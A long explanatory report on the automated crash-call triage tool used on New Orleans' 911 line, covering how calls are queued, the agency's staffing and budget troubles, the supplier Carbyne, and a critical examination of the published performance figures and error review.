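# AI on the 911 line in New Orleans

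## How New Orleans answers 911 calls, and why one crash can delay other callers

New Orleans uses artificial intelligence (AI) on its 911 line only when every call-taker is busy and someone calls from close to a car crash that the center already knows about. An automated voice asks whether the caller is reporting that crash, and a caller who says anything but "yes" goes to a human. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), the public agency that runs the line, has used this triage tool since the fall of 2023, according to its explainer *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). Most people first heard of it in August 2026 from an inaccurate Shreveport Times story, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human* (2026), which the paper has since corrected. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, as Axios reported in *No, AI isn't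 answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), and worried residents called the mayor's office and City Council members.

OPCD dates from 1982. It runs 911 and 311, the city's number for information and non-emergency service requests, and dispatches police, fire and ambulance crews. It has a workforce of more than 140, according to its media kit. In 2021 it handled more than 1 million calls of all kinds, by its own count (2022). Karl Fasold, formerly the agency's director of technology, has been its executive director since 2023, and most of the publicly available figures on its recent performance come from him.

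### From the ring to the crew

A 911 call goes to a call-taker, officially called an emergency communications specialist. If none is free, the call waits in a queue. The call-taker first asks where the emergency is, so that help can still set out if the line drops. According to OPCD's *FAQ's* page, responders leave after the first few answers, while the call-taker stays on the line to ask more questions.

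Call-takers ask questions from a commercial protocol, and the answers determine a code. According to OPCD's *Regular Board Meeting* minutes (2025), Fasold told his board in September 2025 that a working group of OPCD and police staff had decided in advance what type of police incident each code stands for and how urgent it is. The incident then appears in the computer-aided dispatch system (CAD), the software that lists open incidents, their locations and the crews assigned to them. A dispatcher reads the list and sends a crew. Dispatching is a separate, more senior job that OPCD fills from among its call-takers, although its advertisement for an *Emergency Communications Dispatcher I* also lists answering calls as a duty.

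Motorola, which supplies the CAD system, says in a case study on New Orleans that the software groups several calls about one incident into a single report. Twenty calls about a crash can therefore appear as one incident on the dispatcher's screen, but someone still has to answer each call.

The board minutes give a timeline of one call. At 10:11 a.m. on August 14, 2025, a Spanish-speaking woman reported that her special-needs son had left the house and was missing. The call-taker brought in an interpreter, who dropped off the line during a long answer, and a second interpreter had to repeat the question. The incident entered CAD at 10:20. The mother had last seen her son at 3 a.m., well past the protocol's 30-minute cut-off, so the protocol treated the disappearance as a past event and lowered its priority. She called again at 11:01 with more information, and the dispatcher received the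 upgraded incident at 11:07, but no police unit was free. At 11:09 the dispatcher announced over the radio that the case was still waiting, and a police supervisor had it upgraded again. Units went out at 3 p.m.

The first call took up nine minutes of those four hours and 49 minutes. Most of the rest was spent waiting for the police, and changing how phones are answered would not have shortened that wait. Several board members thought the 30-minute rule was too strict for missing children, and Fasold agreed that the priorities should be reviewed.

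Even for urgent calls, this last stage takes about 10 minutes. An audit by the New Orleans Office of Inspector General (2026) found that ambulances took an average of 10 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the highest-priority cases, those classed as cardiac arrest or imminent death. The New Orleans Police Department reported a median emergency response time of 10.4 minutes in 2024, measured from incident to arrival, which probably leaves out any time the caller spent waiting for someone to pick up. A minute in the phone queue is short by comparison, but it adds to the wait for a patient whose heart has stopped.

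### Why the queue cannot tell a heart attack from a crash report

A call to OPCD can wait first in the phone queue and then, once it is an incident in CAD, for a dispatcher to send a crew. The center answers calls in the order they arrive, because until someone speaks to the caller it has only a phone number and an approximate location. Each incident in CAD has a priority, so a dispatcher can send a crew to a shooting before a stolen bicycle.

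A car crash can delay other callers because so many people see it and call 911. Each crash in the parish brings "pretty much" 20 or more calls, Fasold told the radio station WWL. Audacy reported the interview in *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, an undated article that was online by May 2026. *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a Times-Picayune story from the spring of 2026 that Government Technology republished, quotes a much higher figure of "hundreds of callers" for a rush-hour accident. That figure comes from Alex Dizengof, chief technology officer of Carbyne, which supplies both OPCD's phone system and the triage tool. Both may be right, since Fasold was describing crashes in general and Dizengof was describing the worst hours, but Fasold's figure is the safer one to use because Dizengof has a product to sell.

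Twenty calls about one crash are enough to cause a harmful delay for another caller. In an example with invented round numbers, ten call-takers are free when two cars collide at a busy junction and 20 drivers call at once. Ten get through and ten wait. A moment later, a woman across town calls because her husband has collapsed. She is eleventh in the queue, which Dizengof described as "blind." If each crash call lasts a minute, the ten waiting drivers get through after one minute and she reaches a call-taker after two. By then, 19 of the 20 drivers have told the center what it already knew from the first.

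Call-takers cannot ignore drivers who report the same crash, because nobody can know whether a call adds anything new before hearing it. The fifteenth driver may be the one who noticed a child in the back seat. A call that ends before anyone answers counts as abandoned, and OPCD normally has to call the person back, so a driver who gives up after 30 seconds only delays the work. The center lacked a way to ask drivers one question while they waited, which the triage tool now provides.

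### How quickly OPCD answers

The National Emergency Number Association, a professional body for 911 centers, sets the usual American standard, which is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20 seconds. OPCD mainly uses this standard today, but it has used others, so its older figures may not be directly comparable.

In 2019 OPCD answered 94.37% of calls within 15 seconds, according to the City of New Orleans' *Percent of 911 calls answered within 15 seconds*, a page that shows results for only three quarters of that year. That would comfortably pass the present 15-second test, but it narrowly missed the goal OPCD most often cited at the time, which was 95% in 15 seconds. The Lens, a New Orleans news site that obtained the agency's monthly call reports in 2019, noted that OPCD left abandoned calls out of this measure. Excluding them makes the result look better, because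 callers who hang up have often been waiting. In the spring of 2016, when the agency still counted abandoned calls against its performance, it met its target only about 80% of the time.

In January 2019 New Orleans merged 311 into the 911 center and trained all the emergency call-takers to handle both. Mayor LaToya Cantrell had proposed the merger in her budget. Under her proposal, 311 would run around the clock instead of during office hours, and the city would save $900,000 a year on a separate call center. The merger brought OPCD between 15,000 and 20,000 extra calls a month about garbage, streetlights and drainage, roughly a quarter of all the calls in the reports.

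Emergency callers waited longer afterwards. In May 2018, 892 emergency calls, or 1.7% of those answered, rang for more than 15 seconds before someone picked up. In May 2019, 2,875 did, or 5.5%. Calls that rang for at least 15 seconds before the caller gave up rose from 306 to 847. The number of answered emergency calls fell slightly, from 52,753 to 51,998, so a rush of emergencies cannot explain the longer waits. Vacancies may explain part of the increase, since OPCD was covering empty posts with overtime. But Tyrell Morris, the director at the time, accepted that the 311 calls had slowed the answering of 911, and called it an impact the agency had "anticipated for and planned for".

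In a 2019 opinion, the state Attorney General's office raised a different objection, that a district created to run an emergency number was "likely" acting improperly in running an information line. OPCD still runs both the emergency number and the information line.

Five years later, the delays were much worse. In mid-2024, around when the technology news site StateScoop published Wood's *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI* (2024), OPCD was answering only 70 to 80% of calls within 15 seconds. The triage tool had been running for more than six months by then. By September 2025 the share had recovered to between 85 and 90%, still just short of the target. Fasold credited the improvement to extra city funding, which had let him refill call-taker posts, and he expected to reach the target once the newest recruits finished training.

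Board members can follow the figure on a live dashboard, broken down by year, month and day. The figure could be confused with Fasold's statement in the 2026 WWL interview that callers reach a human "90 percent of the time", which describes how often a human answers rather than how fast.

### Staff and money

The published staffing figures do not fit together easily.

| Date | Shortage | Source |
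|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 18 call-takers short; a third of positions unfilled | Wood |
| September 2024 | 8 vacancies for call-takers and 9 for dispatchers | OPCD's *Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) |
| September 2025 | Call-taker posts refilled, with seven recruits still in training; 13 vacancies in Operations | OPCD minutes |
| Spring 2026 | About 40% short of full staffing | Government Technology |

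The two figures from 2024 may describe nearly the same shortage. The September vacancies total 17, and the 18 "call-takers" of July could include dispatchers, since news reports often use one job title for both. Alternatively, OPCD may have hired call-takers over the summer. The "third" presumably refers to a group smaller than the whole operations staff, such as call-takers alone, because 18 is only about 12% of the 148 operations posts in OPCD's 2019 budget.

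The staffing figures from September 2025 and the spring of 2026 differ much more. Thirteen vacancies out of some 148 posts is 9%, while a 40% shortfall would be about 59 posts. Fasold had warned the board that without more money he might lose up to eight posts through attrition, but that would account for only a small part of the difference. Most likely, the two figures measure different things, with the 13 counting posts that OPCD had money to fill and the 40% comparing its staff with the number it thinks it needs. Neither source states this, and the 40% is Fasold's own estimate.

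In 2024 OPCD required overtime for four months to cover empty posts, then dropped the requirement when staff began to quit and so made the shortage worse. In a discussion of money, the September 2024 minutes record only that the agency suspended mandatory overtime "for several reasons". OPCD had left its required pension contributions out of its 2023 budget request. It stopped paying them that September and met payroll by drawing on $2.5 million the city had given it for a fire-station alerting project.

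Recruits take time to train. An undated job-board copy of OPCD's advertisement for an *Emergency Communications Specialist Recruit* offers $18.91 an hour during six weeks of training, then $21.17 an hour on rotating 12-hour shifts. In 2019, new staff spent another three months learning on the job after classroom training. A staff shortage also affects call-taking more than radio dispatch, because crews in the field depend on dispatchers for their safety and Fasold has promised the board never to run short of dispatchers.

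Most of OPCD's money comes from the city. A charge on telephone lines was expected to bring in about $6 million in 2026, while OPCD requested a budget of $28.7 million, including $18 million for personnel. The request was $4 million higher than the year before. Fasold told the board that without the increase, call-takers who left would not be replaced and answer times would rise. At least part of the equipment he wanted seems not to have been funded, since in May 2026 OPCD asked the city for $3.2 million for its call-recording system and a video wall, in a capital request for 2027 to 2031 (2026). The June agenda for OPCD's *Regular Board Meeting* (2026) included a change to the charge on wireless lines.

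Whether money alone would fully staff the 911 center is disputed, and OPCD has argued both sides. The Times-Picayune story attributed the 40% shortfall to "fiscal uncertainty". In August 2026, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold wrote that 911 centers everywhere struggle to reach full staffing "even with funding to do so". The events of 2025 support the funding explanation. The city paid for more call-takers, OPCD found people to take the jobs, and the share of calls answered within 15 seconds rose by at least five percentage points.

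## How the crash-call triage tool works

However many call-takers OPCD employs, a crash at rush hour can still occupy all of them, and the triage tool comes into play only then. OPCD's explainer of August 8, 2026 gives the fullest public statement of the rules. The corrected Shreveport Times story, Tyler's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), repeats them almost word for word. As a procedure, they run like this:

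1. Does the center already have a report of a crash, and has it notified responders? If not, the tool plays no part.
2. Is any call-taker free? If so, a human answers.
3. Is the caller within 200 meters of the crash? If not, the call waits in the ordinary queue.
4. An automated voice says that this is New Orleans 911 and asks whether the call is about the accident at a named location. Any answer except "yes" sends the call back to the queue for a human.
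5. After a "yes", the voice says that 911 knows about the accident. Anyone who was in the crash or has something to add should stay on the line. Everyone else may hang up.

Carbyne connected its system to CAD, which gives the tool the location of every live crash in the city, as Fasold explained in the story that Government Technology republished. A driver going 30 miles an hour travels 200 meters, about 650 feet, in 15 seconds. Someone who passes a wreck and calls half a minute later may therefore be outside the 200-meter radius and have to wait for a human like anyone else.

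The tool helps only with calls that arrive after a crash is on record, so it cannot help with the first burst. When 20 drivers call within seconds of a collision, the center has no record of it yet, and the drivers who fail to get through wait. OPCD's rules apply to a call that "then comes in", which suggests that the software does not question callers who were already in the queue when the crash entered CAD.

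The rules set no minimum number of calls. If a storm or a large fire has tied up all the call-takers, the second person to report a minor collision could hear the automated voice.

OPCD writes that a caller goes back to the queue after "anything other than 'YES' (in any language)", which is ambiguous. Axios took this to mean that any other word, whatever the language, leads to a human, in which case a Spanish speaker who answers "sí" returns to the queue. It could also mean that "sí" counts as a yes. This second reading is probably right, because OPCD told Kurt Knutsson, for a column Fox News published in August 2026, that the tool supports multiple languages. OPCD also told him that when the software cannot understand a caller at all, the call goes to a human or back to the queue.

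### A driver, a passenger and a neighbor

Suppose two cars have collided on a residential street, police are on the way, and every call-taker is busy. Three people within 200 meters now dial 911.

A driver passing the wreck answers yes to the tool's question, hears that 911 knows about the crash and hangs up, so no call-taker has to speak to her. Most callers do this, usually with an "Okay, thank you", Fasold told WWL radio in an interview reported by Audacy.

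A passenger who broke his wrist in the crash also truthfully answers yes when asked whether he is calling about it. At this point the software can't distinguish him from the driver. It next asks people who were in the crash to stay on the line. He will reach a call-taker, when one is free, only if he hears that request and follows it.

If a man calls about chest pain from a house near a crash, the automated voice asks him about the crash, which he may not have heard. When he answers "no" or "I think I'm having a heart attack", his call goes back to the queue. The tool operates only when all call-takers are busy, so the question delays him little if he keeps his place in line. OPCD's explainer says such callers are "returned to the 911 call queue" but doesn't specify their position in it. Axios wrote that they go back to a human "immediately", which can be true only if a call-taker has become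 free during the exchange.

The time the neighbor saves depends on the drivers ahead of him. Suppose he is eleventh in the queue, behind ten drivers, and faces a two-minute wait, like the woman whose husband collapsed. If one driver says yes and hangs up, he moves up to tenth, joins the first ten callers to get through, and waits one minute. Real calls end at different times, so the saving would rarely be exactly one minute, but each driver who hangs up moves everyone behind up a place, including a heart patient five miles away who never hears the voice.

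The name "triage" is slightly misleading, because in a hospital it means sorting patients by urgency. Carbyne's *Emergency Call Triage* page advertises a product that "prioritizes emergency calls", but OPCD told Fox News that the tool cannot determine how urgently staff should handle a call. A man who tells the automated voice he has chest pain does not move ahead of someone reporting a stolen bicycle, because the software only reduces the number of calls ahead of him.

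### Limits, recordings and callbacks

OPCD told Fox News that the tool cannot send responders. It also cannot end a call, so a caller who ignores the invitation to hang up stays connected. A call that does not fit the crash scenario goes to a human by default.

OPCD also said that the tool is not a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which composes its replies as it goes. The exchange OPCD describes does not need one, because the software only has to put a location into a set question and then recognize a single word.

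Carbyne's own marketing is hard to reconcile with OPCD's statement. In *Human-Centered AI*, Zacuto, the company's director of product marketing, lists Emergency Call Triage among features that use generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, sound or images. He writes that the feature "generates categorization" of calls during surges, but much simpler programs can also sort calls into categories. He may be using the term loosely, since he applies it to the whole product range at once. Carbyne may also sell a newer version than the one in New Orleans, or the generative part may be only a synthetic voice. OPCD's statement is the better guide to its own tool because it addresses that specific point, though an agency can be wrong about what is inside a supplier's product.

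The two also describe training data differently. According to Fox News, OPCD trained the tool on recordings of local 911 calls to help it handle New Orleans accents and street names. Zacuto writes that Carbyne does not use customers' data to train its models "as part of normal operations", and that it obtains consent where applicable when it does collect data for training. Both accounts can be true if OPCD, which helped develop the tool, agreed to an exception. Neither gives the number or age of the recordings. OPCD told Fox News that it does not upload the calls the tool now handles to any outside language model.

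OPCD logs the usual data and keeps the audio for every call the automated voice answers, so detectives looking for witnesses to a crash can trace callers who never spoke to a call-taker.

If a caller hangs up after answering "yes", the call does not count as abandoned, Fasold told WWL, "so we don't have to try to call you back". The tool therefore saves call-takers the conversation and the return call they would otherwise have to make to a driver who gave up waiting. According to Fox News, a caller who goes back into the queue for a human and then hangs up still gets a call back once staff have worked through the queue. OPCD nevertheless advises people to stay on the line.

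These rules don't make clear whether the passenger with the broken wrist would get a return call. He says yes, stays on the line as instructed, and hangs up after two minutes. OPCD will call him back if it counts him as a caller waiting for a human, but doesn't have to if it counts him as someone who said yes and left. The Fox News account suggests he would get a call, because it covers any call that has entered the human queue, but OPCD's explainer doesn't address his case directly.

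### From surges of any kind to car crashes

OPCD first described the tool more broadly. In June 2023, Tyrell Morris, then its executive director, demonstrated it with Carbyne at the National Emergency Number Association's conference in Dallas. OPCD's announcement described "revolutionary" software that would detect a spike in calls about the same incident and automatically tell callers that the center was aware of it (Orleans Parish Communication District, 2023). The announcement did not mention car crashes, a radius, or a question for callers to answer. OPCD expected to start in the fourth quarter of that year.

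Carbyne still markets this wider version. Its Emergency Call Triage page gives multi-car pile-ups and three-alarm fires as examples of surges. Its Artificial Intelligence page lists the detection of "mass-caller events" and an "optional self-dismiss" for uninvolved callers, which apparently means letting them hang up on their own. OPCD's version instead starts from a crash in CAD and a caller nearby, and doesn't need a spike in calls about that crash.

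The focus on crashes came from OPCD's own records. Fasold's staff often struggled with surges in calls, so he worked with Carbyne to find the cause. Dizengof said the data pointed to crashes in the morning and evening rush hours. Neither man dated the analysis in the Times-Picayune story, so it may have come before or after the June announcement.

Crashes also suit a simple rule because a wreck stays in one place. A caller's distance from it is a reasonable guide to what they have seen, and most callers report the same thing. A question that fits a crash would work poorly for a shooting, which also produces many calls, because a gunman moves and each new caller may know where he has gone.

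Carbyne's undated case study *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* gives the product's full name as AI-V Emergency Call Triage and describes OPCD as a member of the company's early-access program, in which customers help develop a product. New Orleans therefore adopted the tool before it was finished or had a record elsewhere. OPCD told Fox News that it tested the tool for several months before using it on live calls, and that its staff then reviewed every call the tool handled in the first three months.

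In July 2024, Wood still described OPCD as "testing" the tool in a StateScoop article. This is consistent with a 2023 start, because an agency can test a system on real callers. By May 2026, Fasold was describing the current rules on the radio. According to Fox News, OPCD has since explored whether the tool could handle other clusters of calls, but only in a test environment. In OPCD's statement of August 7, 2026, Fasold wrote that the agency would not extend the tool to other 911 calls "until and unless we can ensure its functionality".

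### Where accounts of the tool differ

Several published descriptions of the tool disagree, most widely on when OPCD started using it. In an August 7 statement, Fasold said OPCD had been using it "for the past two years", which points to the summer of 2024. His agency's explainer, published the next day, gives the fall of 2023. The original Shreveport Times story, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), described OPCD as "currently testing" the tool in July 2026. Salinas's Daily Wire article, *Major U.S. City Is Handing Its 911 Calls Over To AI*, reported that it "went live in late July".

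| Point | Better-supported account | Conflicting account |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 200 meters (OPCD, August 2026; Audacy, by May 2026; Government Technology, spring 2026) | 100 meters, in some other descriptions |
| Crashes covered | All live crashes (Government Technology, spring 2026) | One crash at a time, in some other descriptions |
| When it answers | Only when every call-taker is busy (OPCD, August 2026; Audacy, by May 2026) | Whenever someone calls from near a live crash (Government Technology, spring 2026) |
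| Start of use | Fall 2023 (OPCD, August 8, 2026) | About two years before August 2026 (OPCD, August 7, 2026; Tyler's corrected story); still in testing in July 2026 (Tyler's original story); late July 2026 (Salinas) |

The tool most likely launched in the fall of 2023. That date is the most specific, it matches the plan OPCD announced that June, and the Times-Picayune also reported that AI agents had been answering 911 calls since 2023. Fasold may have been rounding, or counting from the end of a trial period. The two claims about July 2026 are wrong, since Fasold had discussed the tool on the radio months earlier. Tyler's "currently testing" closely resembles the summary of Wood's article, which was two years old by then. Salinas may have mistaken the date of the Shreveport Times story, July 28, for the launch date.

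OPCD and Fasold have been consistent about the radius in 2026. Limits of 100 meters and one crash at a time could both have been cautious early settings that OPCD later relaxed, though OPCD did not mention such a change in its August statements. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, and roughly quadruples the number of homes whose residents could hear a question about a crash when they are calling about something else.

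Covering all live crashes creates a small problem. When two wrecks are less than 400 meters apart, their circles overlap, and a caller in the overlap could hear about the wrong one. If the caller answers "no", the call goes to a human, so the tool probably just misses a duplicate. It would be worse if the caller said "yes" without listening closely to the location, particularly if they had seen a third crash that nobody has reported.

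Fasold told WWL that the tool takes calls only when all call-takers are busy, and OPCD repeated this in both of its August statements. This condition matters most to callers, because without it a man with chest pain near a crash could be answering a machine's question while a call-taker sat idle. The Times-Picayune story, published around the time of Fasold's comments, says anyone near a live crash is "immediately routed" to the AI agent and mentions no other condition, but the newspaper probably left it out for brevity.

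### Carbyne and its new owner

Carbyne, which began as an Israeli start-up, sells cloud-based phone systems and other software to emergency centers. The Times-Picayune reported that the company had recently replaced OPCD's older 911 system with a cloud-based one when it was working on the AI agent.

Axon, the American company that makes TASER weapons and police body cameras, now owns all of Carbyne. The Jerusalem Post reported the acquisition agreement in November 2025. Axon already held about 10.7% of the company and bought the remaining 89.3% on February 18, 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American financial regulators. It paid roughly $550 million in cash, after subtracting the cash that Carbyne held and some stock-related costs. Axon valued its earlier stake at $67.2 million, which implies a price of about $628 million for the whole company.

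Carbyne's call-handling system is now part of a larger product. In *Axon 911*, Elichai, who founded and runs Carbyne, describes a platform that joins the system to Axon's police equipment and to AI software from Prepared, another emergency-communications company, which Axon bought in October 2025. Audio, transcripts and AI-written summaries from a 911 call can pass into Axon Evidence, which keeps records for review or prosecution. Elichai assured existing customers that "nothing about your platform is changing". He has a commercial interest in keeping those customers, but OPCD mentioned no change to the triage tool in its statements of August 2026, six months after Carbyne's sale.

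Axon took on a patent lawsuit when it acquired Carbyne. CentralSquare Technologies accuses Carbyne of infringing a patent on 911 technology and has asked a federal court in Texas for damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. Carbyne denies the claim and has countersued over a patent of its own. The trial is due in May 2027. Axon does not name the disputed products in its filing, so it is unclear whether the case could affect the tool in New Orleans.

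## What the tool has achieved and how well it has been checked

All the published figures on the triage tool's performance come from Carbyne, which sells it, or from OPCD, which uses it. No independent study of the tool seems to exist. Carbyne's case study is undated, but in it Fasold says roughly a third of his call-taking posts are vacant. Wood reported the same share in July 2024, so the company's figures probably describe the tool's first year.

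| Figure | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,500 "events" triaged in 90 days | Carbyne | Undated, probably 2024 |
| Over 30% fewer redundant calls "among triaged calls" | Carbyne | Undated, probably 2024 |
| Six of 20 calls about a crash triaged automatically | Carbyne | Undated, probably 2024 |
| Up to 16 minutes of staff time saved per crash | Carbyne | Undated, probably 2024 |
| Answers up to 40 seconds faster on average for "distressed callers" | Carbyne | Undated, probably 2024 |
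| Two staff members' worth of work | Fasold | 2024 |
| At least two hours of call-taker time a day | Fasold, in Government Technology | Spring 2026 |
| A human answers 90% of the time | Fasold, in Audacy | By May 2026 |

Two of Carbyne's five figures, the six calls and the 16 minutes, appear to come from applying the 30% to a typical crash, since six is 30% of 20 calls. Carbyne presents both as forecasts, saying the tool "can be expected to" triage six calls and has "the potential" to save the time. The other three figures, the count of events, the 30% and the 40 seconds, may be measurements, but Carbyne does not explain how it made any of them. It also gives the daily average as "over 40 events", although 3,500 events in 90 days is about 39 a day.

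### Half an hour a day or two hours

Sixteen minutes over six calls averages 2 minutes 40 seconds a call. If an "event" is one call answered by the tool, and 30% of those callers hang up without speaking to a human, the tool would spare call-takers about 12 calls a day. That is 31 minutes of work, a quarter of Fasold's minimum.

The gap depends largely on what Carbyne counted.

| Meaning of "event" | Calls spared per day | Time saved per day |
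|---|---|---|
| A call the tool answered, with 30% of callers hanging up | 12 | 31 minutes |
| A call that ended with the tool, so that no human took it | 39 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| A crash, with six calls spared each time | 233 | More than 10 hours |

The 39 a day cannot plausibly be crashes, although Carbyne's marketing elsewhere uses the term "mass-caller events", which would suggest them. At 20 calls each, 39 crashes would produce about 780 calls a day. Monthly totals in OPCD's *2025 Budget Proposal* (2024) work out to about 1,230 calls a day on its 911 lines between March and June 2024, so crashes would have to account for nearly two-thirds of all 911 calls. Yet only the crash reading comes near two staff members' worth of work, since two people on 40-hour weeks work more than 11 hours a day in total.

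If "events" means calls that ended with the tool, the saving is close to Fasold's two hours. This reading also fits his statement that callers reach a human 90% of the time. On the 2024 volumes, the remaining 10% is about 120 calls a day, and 30% of those is 37, almost exactly Carbyne's daily count. But Carbyne's wording makes the 30% a share of the triaged calls themselves.

Fasold may also have included the return calls that staff no longer make to drivers who give up waiting. Alternatively, OPCD may have widened the radius from 100 to 200 meters after Carbyne collected its figures. The tool could then have reached up to four times as many callers, which could have turned half an hour into two hours.

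If every 911 call took 2 minutes 40 seconds, call-takers would spend about 55 hours a day on them. Saving even two of those hours would cut that time by less than 4%.

### What six hang-ups do to a queue

Those two hours matter more than their share of the day suggests, because the tool works only when every call-taker is busy. Carbyne's figures allow a rough calculation of the effect. Suppose nine call-takers are free and a crash is already in CAD from an earlier call. Twenty people then call about the crash at once, and each call takes 160 seconds. Just afterwards, a woman calls about an unrelated emergency.

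Without the tool, nine crash callers get through at once, nine more after 160 seconds, and the last two after 320 seconds. The woman is 21st in line, so she also waits 320 seconds. With the tool, six of the 11 waiting crash callers say yes and hang up, leaving five ahead of her. When the nine call-takers come free after 160 seconds, one of them answers her, so she waits half as long.

The halving comes from assuming that every call lasts the same time, so that all nine call-takers finish at once. Any number of hang-ups from three to 11 would have cut her wait by the same amount. If calls ended at evenly spaced times instead, a call-taker would come free about every 18 seconds, and six hang-ups would cut her wait from 213 seconds to 107.

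The example also assumes that the automated voice takes no time, that all the waiting crash callers are within 200 meters, and that nobody else calls. These assumptions mostly make the tool look better. But the example also leaves out return calls to people who give up waiting, which understates the tool's benefit because it makes some of those calls unnecessary.

Two more call-takers would have helped the woman as much as the tool, because with 11 free instead of nine, she would have gotten through after 160 seconds without it. Fasold may have meant something like this when he compared the tool to two staff members, since two extra people matter most in the few minutes after a crash.

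Carbyne's 40-second figure also makes more sense for a surge than for an ordinary day. In September 2023, around the time the tool came into use, Fasold told his board that OPCD was answering 80% of 911 calls within 10 seconds, according to OPCD's minutes. Those callers could have gained at most 10 seconds each, so an average gain of 40 seconds across all callers would require the other fifth to gain at least 160 seconds each. The "distressed callers" are more likely people who called while crash reports were filling the queue. Carbyne does not say how many of them there were, which matters as much as the 40 seconds.

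### Answer times while the tool was running

If the tool had a large effect on the whole center, that effect might show in OPCD's monthly answer times. OPCD gave these figures to the City Council in its October 2024 budget presentation, along with figures on hiring and departures. The tool was in use in every month shown.

| Month, 2024 | 911 calls | Answered within 15 seconds | Operations staff hired | Operations staff who left |
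|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 39,542 | 83.7% | 10 | 2 |
| April | 35,025 | 74.9% | 9 | 2 |
| May | 38,403 | 74.9% | 0 | 4 |
| June | 36,690 | 77.5% | 0 | 2 |
| July | 38,289 | 87.9% | 18 | 1 |
| August | 39,900 | 92.6% | 2 | 4 |
| September | 38,639 | 92.3% | 0 | 1 |

The share rose by 15 percentage points between June and August, although August was the busiest of the seven months. Staffing is the most likely reason. The 19 people hired in March and April would have been finishing their training over the summer, and OPCD had raised pay, which it credited with better retention and "significant gains towards full staffing". The 18 hired in July could not have contributed much by then, because their class started on July 29.

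OPCD answered calls more slowly after the tool arrived. If it answered 80% of calls within 10 seconds in September 2023, it must have answered at least 80% within 15 seconds. By the following April, it answered 75% within 15 seconds. The tool may not be the cause. In the last three months of 2023, 20 operations staff left and OPCD hired nobody, so the waits might have been even longer without the tool.

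The pattern continued after 2024. In December 2024 the board accepted a budget about $1 million below its request and planned to leave new vacancies open. Its chair, Jennifer Avegno, warned that this would raise answer times during 2025, according to OPCD's minutes. In September 2025 the share was still below the 92% of August and September 2024.

Fasold has given AI some of the credit. In *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a fact sheet from NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, he wrote that OPCD's AI tools had reduced overtime and that his team valued the "improved compliance with call answer times". He gave no figures, and he was describing translation and transcription software as well as crash triage. The fact sheet came out on August 2, 2024. Answer times had improved most in July, when the spring's recruits were probably starting to work alone.

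### How an automated answer changes the statistics

The tool can also improve OPCD's statistics without anyone reaching a human sooner. If a driver hangs up after waiting 30 seconds, the center counts an abandoned call. If the tool answers after 20 seconds and she hangs up 10 seconds later, the center doesn't count one, even though she has spent the same time on the phone and spoken to nobody.

OPCD's June 2023 announcement of the tool quoted Dizengof as saying that it "sharply reduces the problem of abandoned calls". Part of any such reduction comes from a change in counting, but part is real, because a driver who knows that help is coming does not need a return call. To separate the two, OPCD would have to report how many callers hung up before a person or the automated voice answered, how many hung up on the automated voice, and how many of each group it called back.

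Counting the tool's calls can also improve the center's answer-time score without humans answering any faster. Suppose humans answer 90 of 100 calls and the tool answers the other ten. If humans pick up 80 of their calls within 15 seconds, they score 88.9% and miss the 90% standard. If the center counts the tool's ten calls as answered within 15 seconds, its score rises to 90% and it passes.

Dropping the ten calls from the total would also distort the score. Those ten people called when nobody was free, so they would probably have been among the slowest to reach a human, and removing them would raise the score even if nobody else got through faster. It is also unclear how to time a caller who says "no" and returns to the queue, because the clock could stop when the automated voice picks up or when a human does.

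OPCD has not disclosed which counting method it uses. According to its September 2025 minutes, the dashboard for board members covers all emergency calls, including texts and calls to the center's ten-digit emergency numbers, but the minutes give no rule for counting calls the tool answers. The counting method is unlikely to explain the jump in the summer of 2024, since the tool was running before and after it, unless OPCD changed the method in between. The method could still distort comparisons with 2023 or earlier.

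### OPCD's review of the first three months

The best evidence on errors is OPCD's own check of every call from the tool's first three months of live use. The agency told Fox News that staff found no false positives (calls the tool treated as duplicates although the caller needed a human) or false negatives (duplicates the tool missed and passed to a human).

Reviewing every call is much better than reviewing a sample, and it establishes what OPCD's reviewers found in those months. It is weaker evidence about later calls, because a tool that makes a mistake once in 5,000 calls could easily get through its first 3,000 without one.

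Statisticians use the "rule of three" to put a limit on this uncertainty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* calls without an error, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*.

OPCD has not published how many calls it reviewed. If it reviewed 3,500, Carbyne's count for a 90-day period, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/3,500, or about one error in 1,170 calls. At 39 calls a day, that would be one error a month. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but finding no errors in 3,500 calls would not rule out one a month.

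The upper limit is higher for the callers who matter most, those who need a human. Most people who call from beside a wreck are probably just reporting it, and the tool can do them little harm. If only 100 of the 3,500 callers had needed a human, the upper limit for that group would be 3%, because it would be based on only those 100 calls.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognize every error, which is doubtful if they had only the recordings. The passenger with the broken wrist, for instance, might sound like the passing driver if he said "yes" and hung up. Reviewers could discover the error only by checking whether he called again or whether an ambulance crew later treated him. OPCD has not described how it reviews these calls. Fasold told the board in September 2025 that, for calls taken by humans, the compliance team listens to a random selection and to calls about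 major incidents, and compares them with the protocol.

The absence of missed duplicates is hard to reconcile with Carbyne's figures. If the tool cut redundant calls by 30%, the other 70% still reached a human, and each of those was a missed duplicate in the ordinary sense. OPCD probably counted an error only when the software failed to follow its rules, for instance by returning a caller to the queue after a clear "yes". That narrower definition might also exclude wrong diversions that happened because the caller misunderstood the tool.

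The review covered roughly the winter of 2023–24, a year before the tool answered the first two calls about the Bourbon Street attack of January 2025. OPCD told Fox News that its compliance team still audits the tool closely, and OPCD's explainer of August 2026 describes it as "heavily audited". Neither account includes an error count for any period after that winter.

### What an independent evaluation would need

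An evaluator would need to know how many callers the automated voice has spoken to, and how many of them said yes and hung up, said yes and stayed on the line, said something else, or gave an answer the software did not understand. These counts would be enough to show what Carbyne means by "event".

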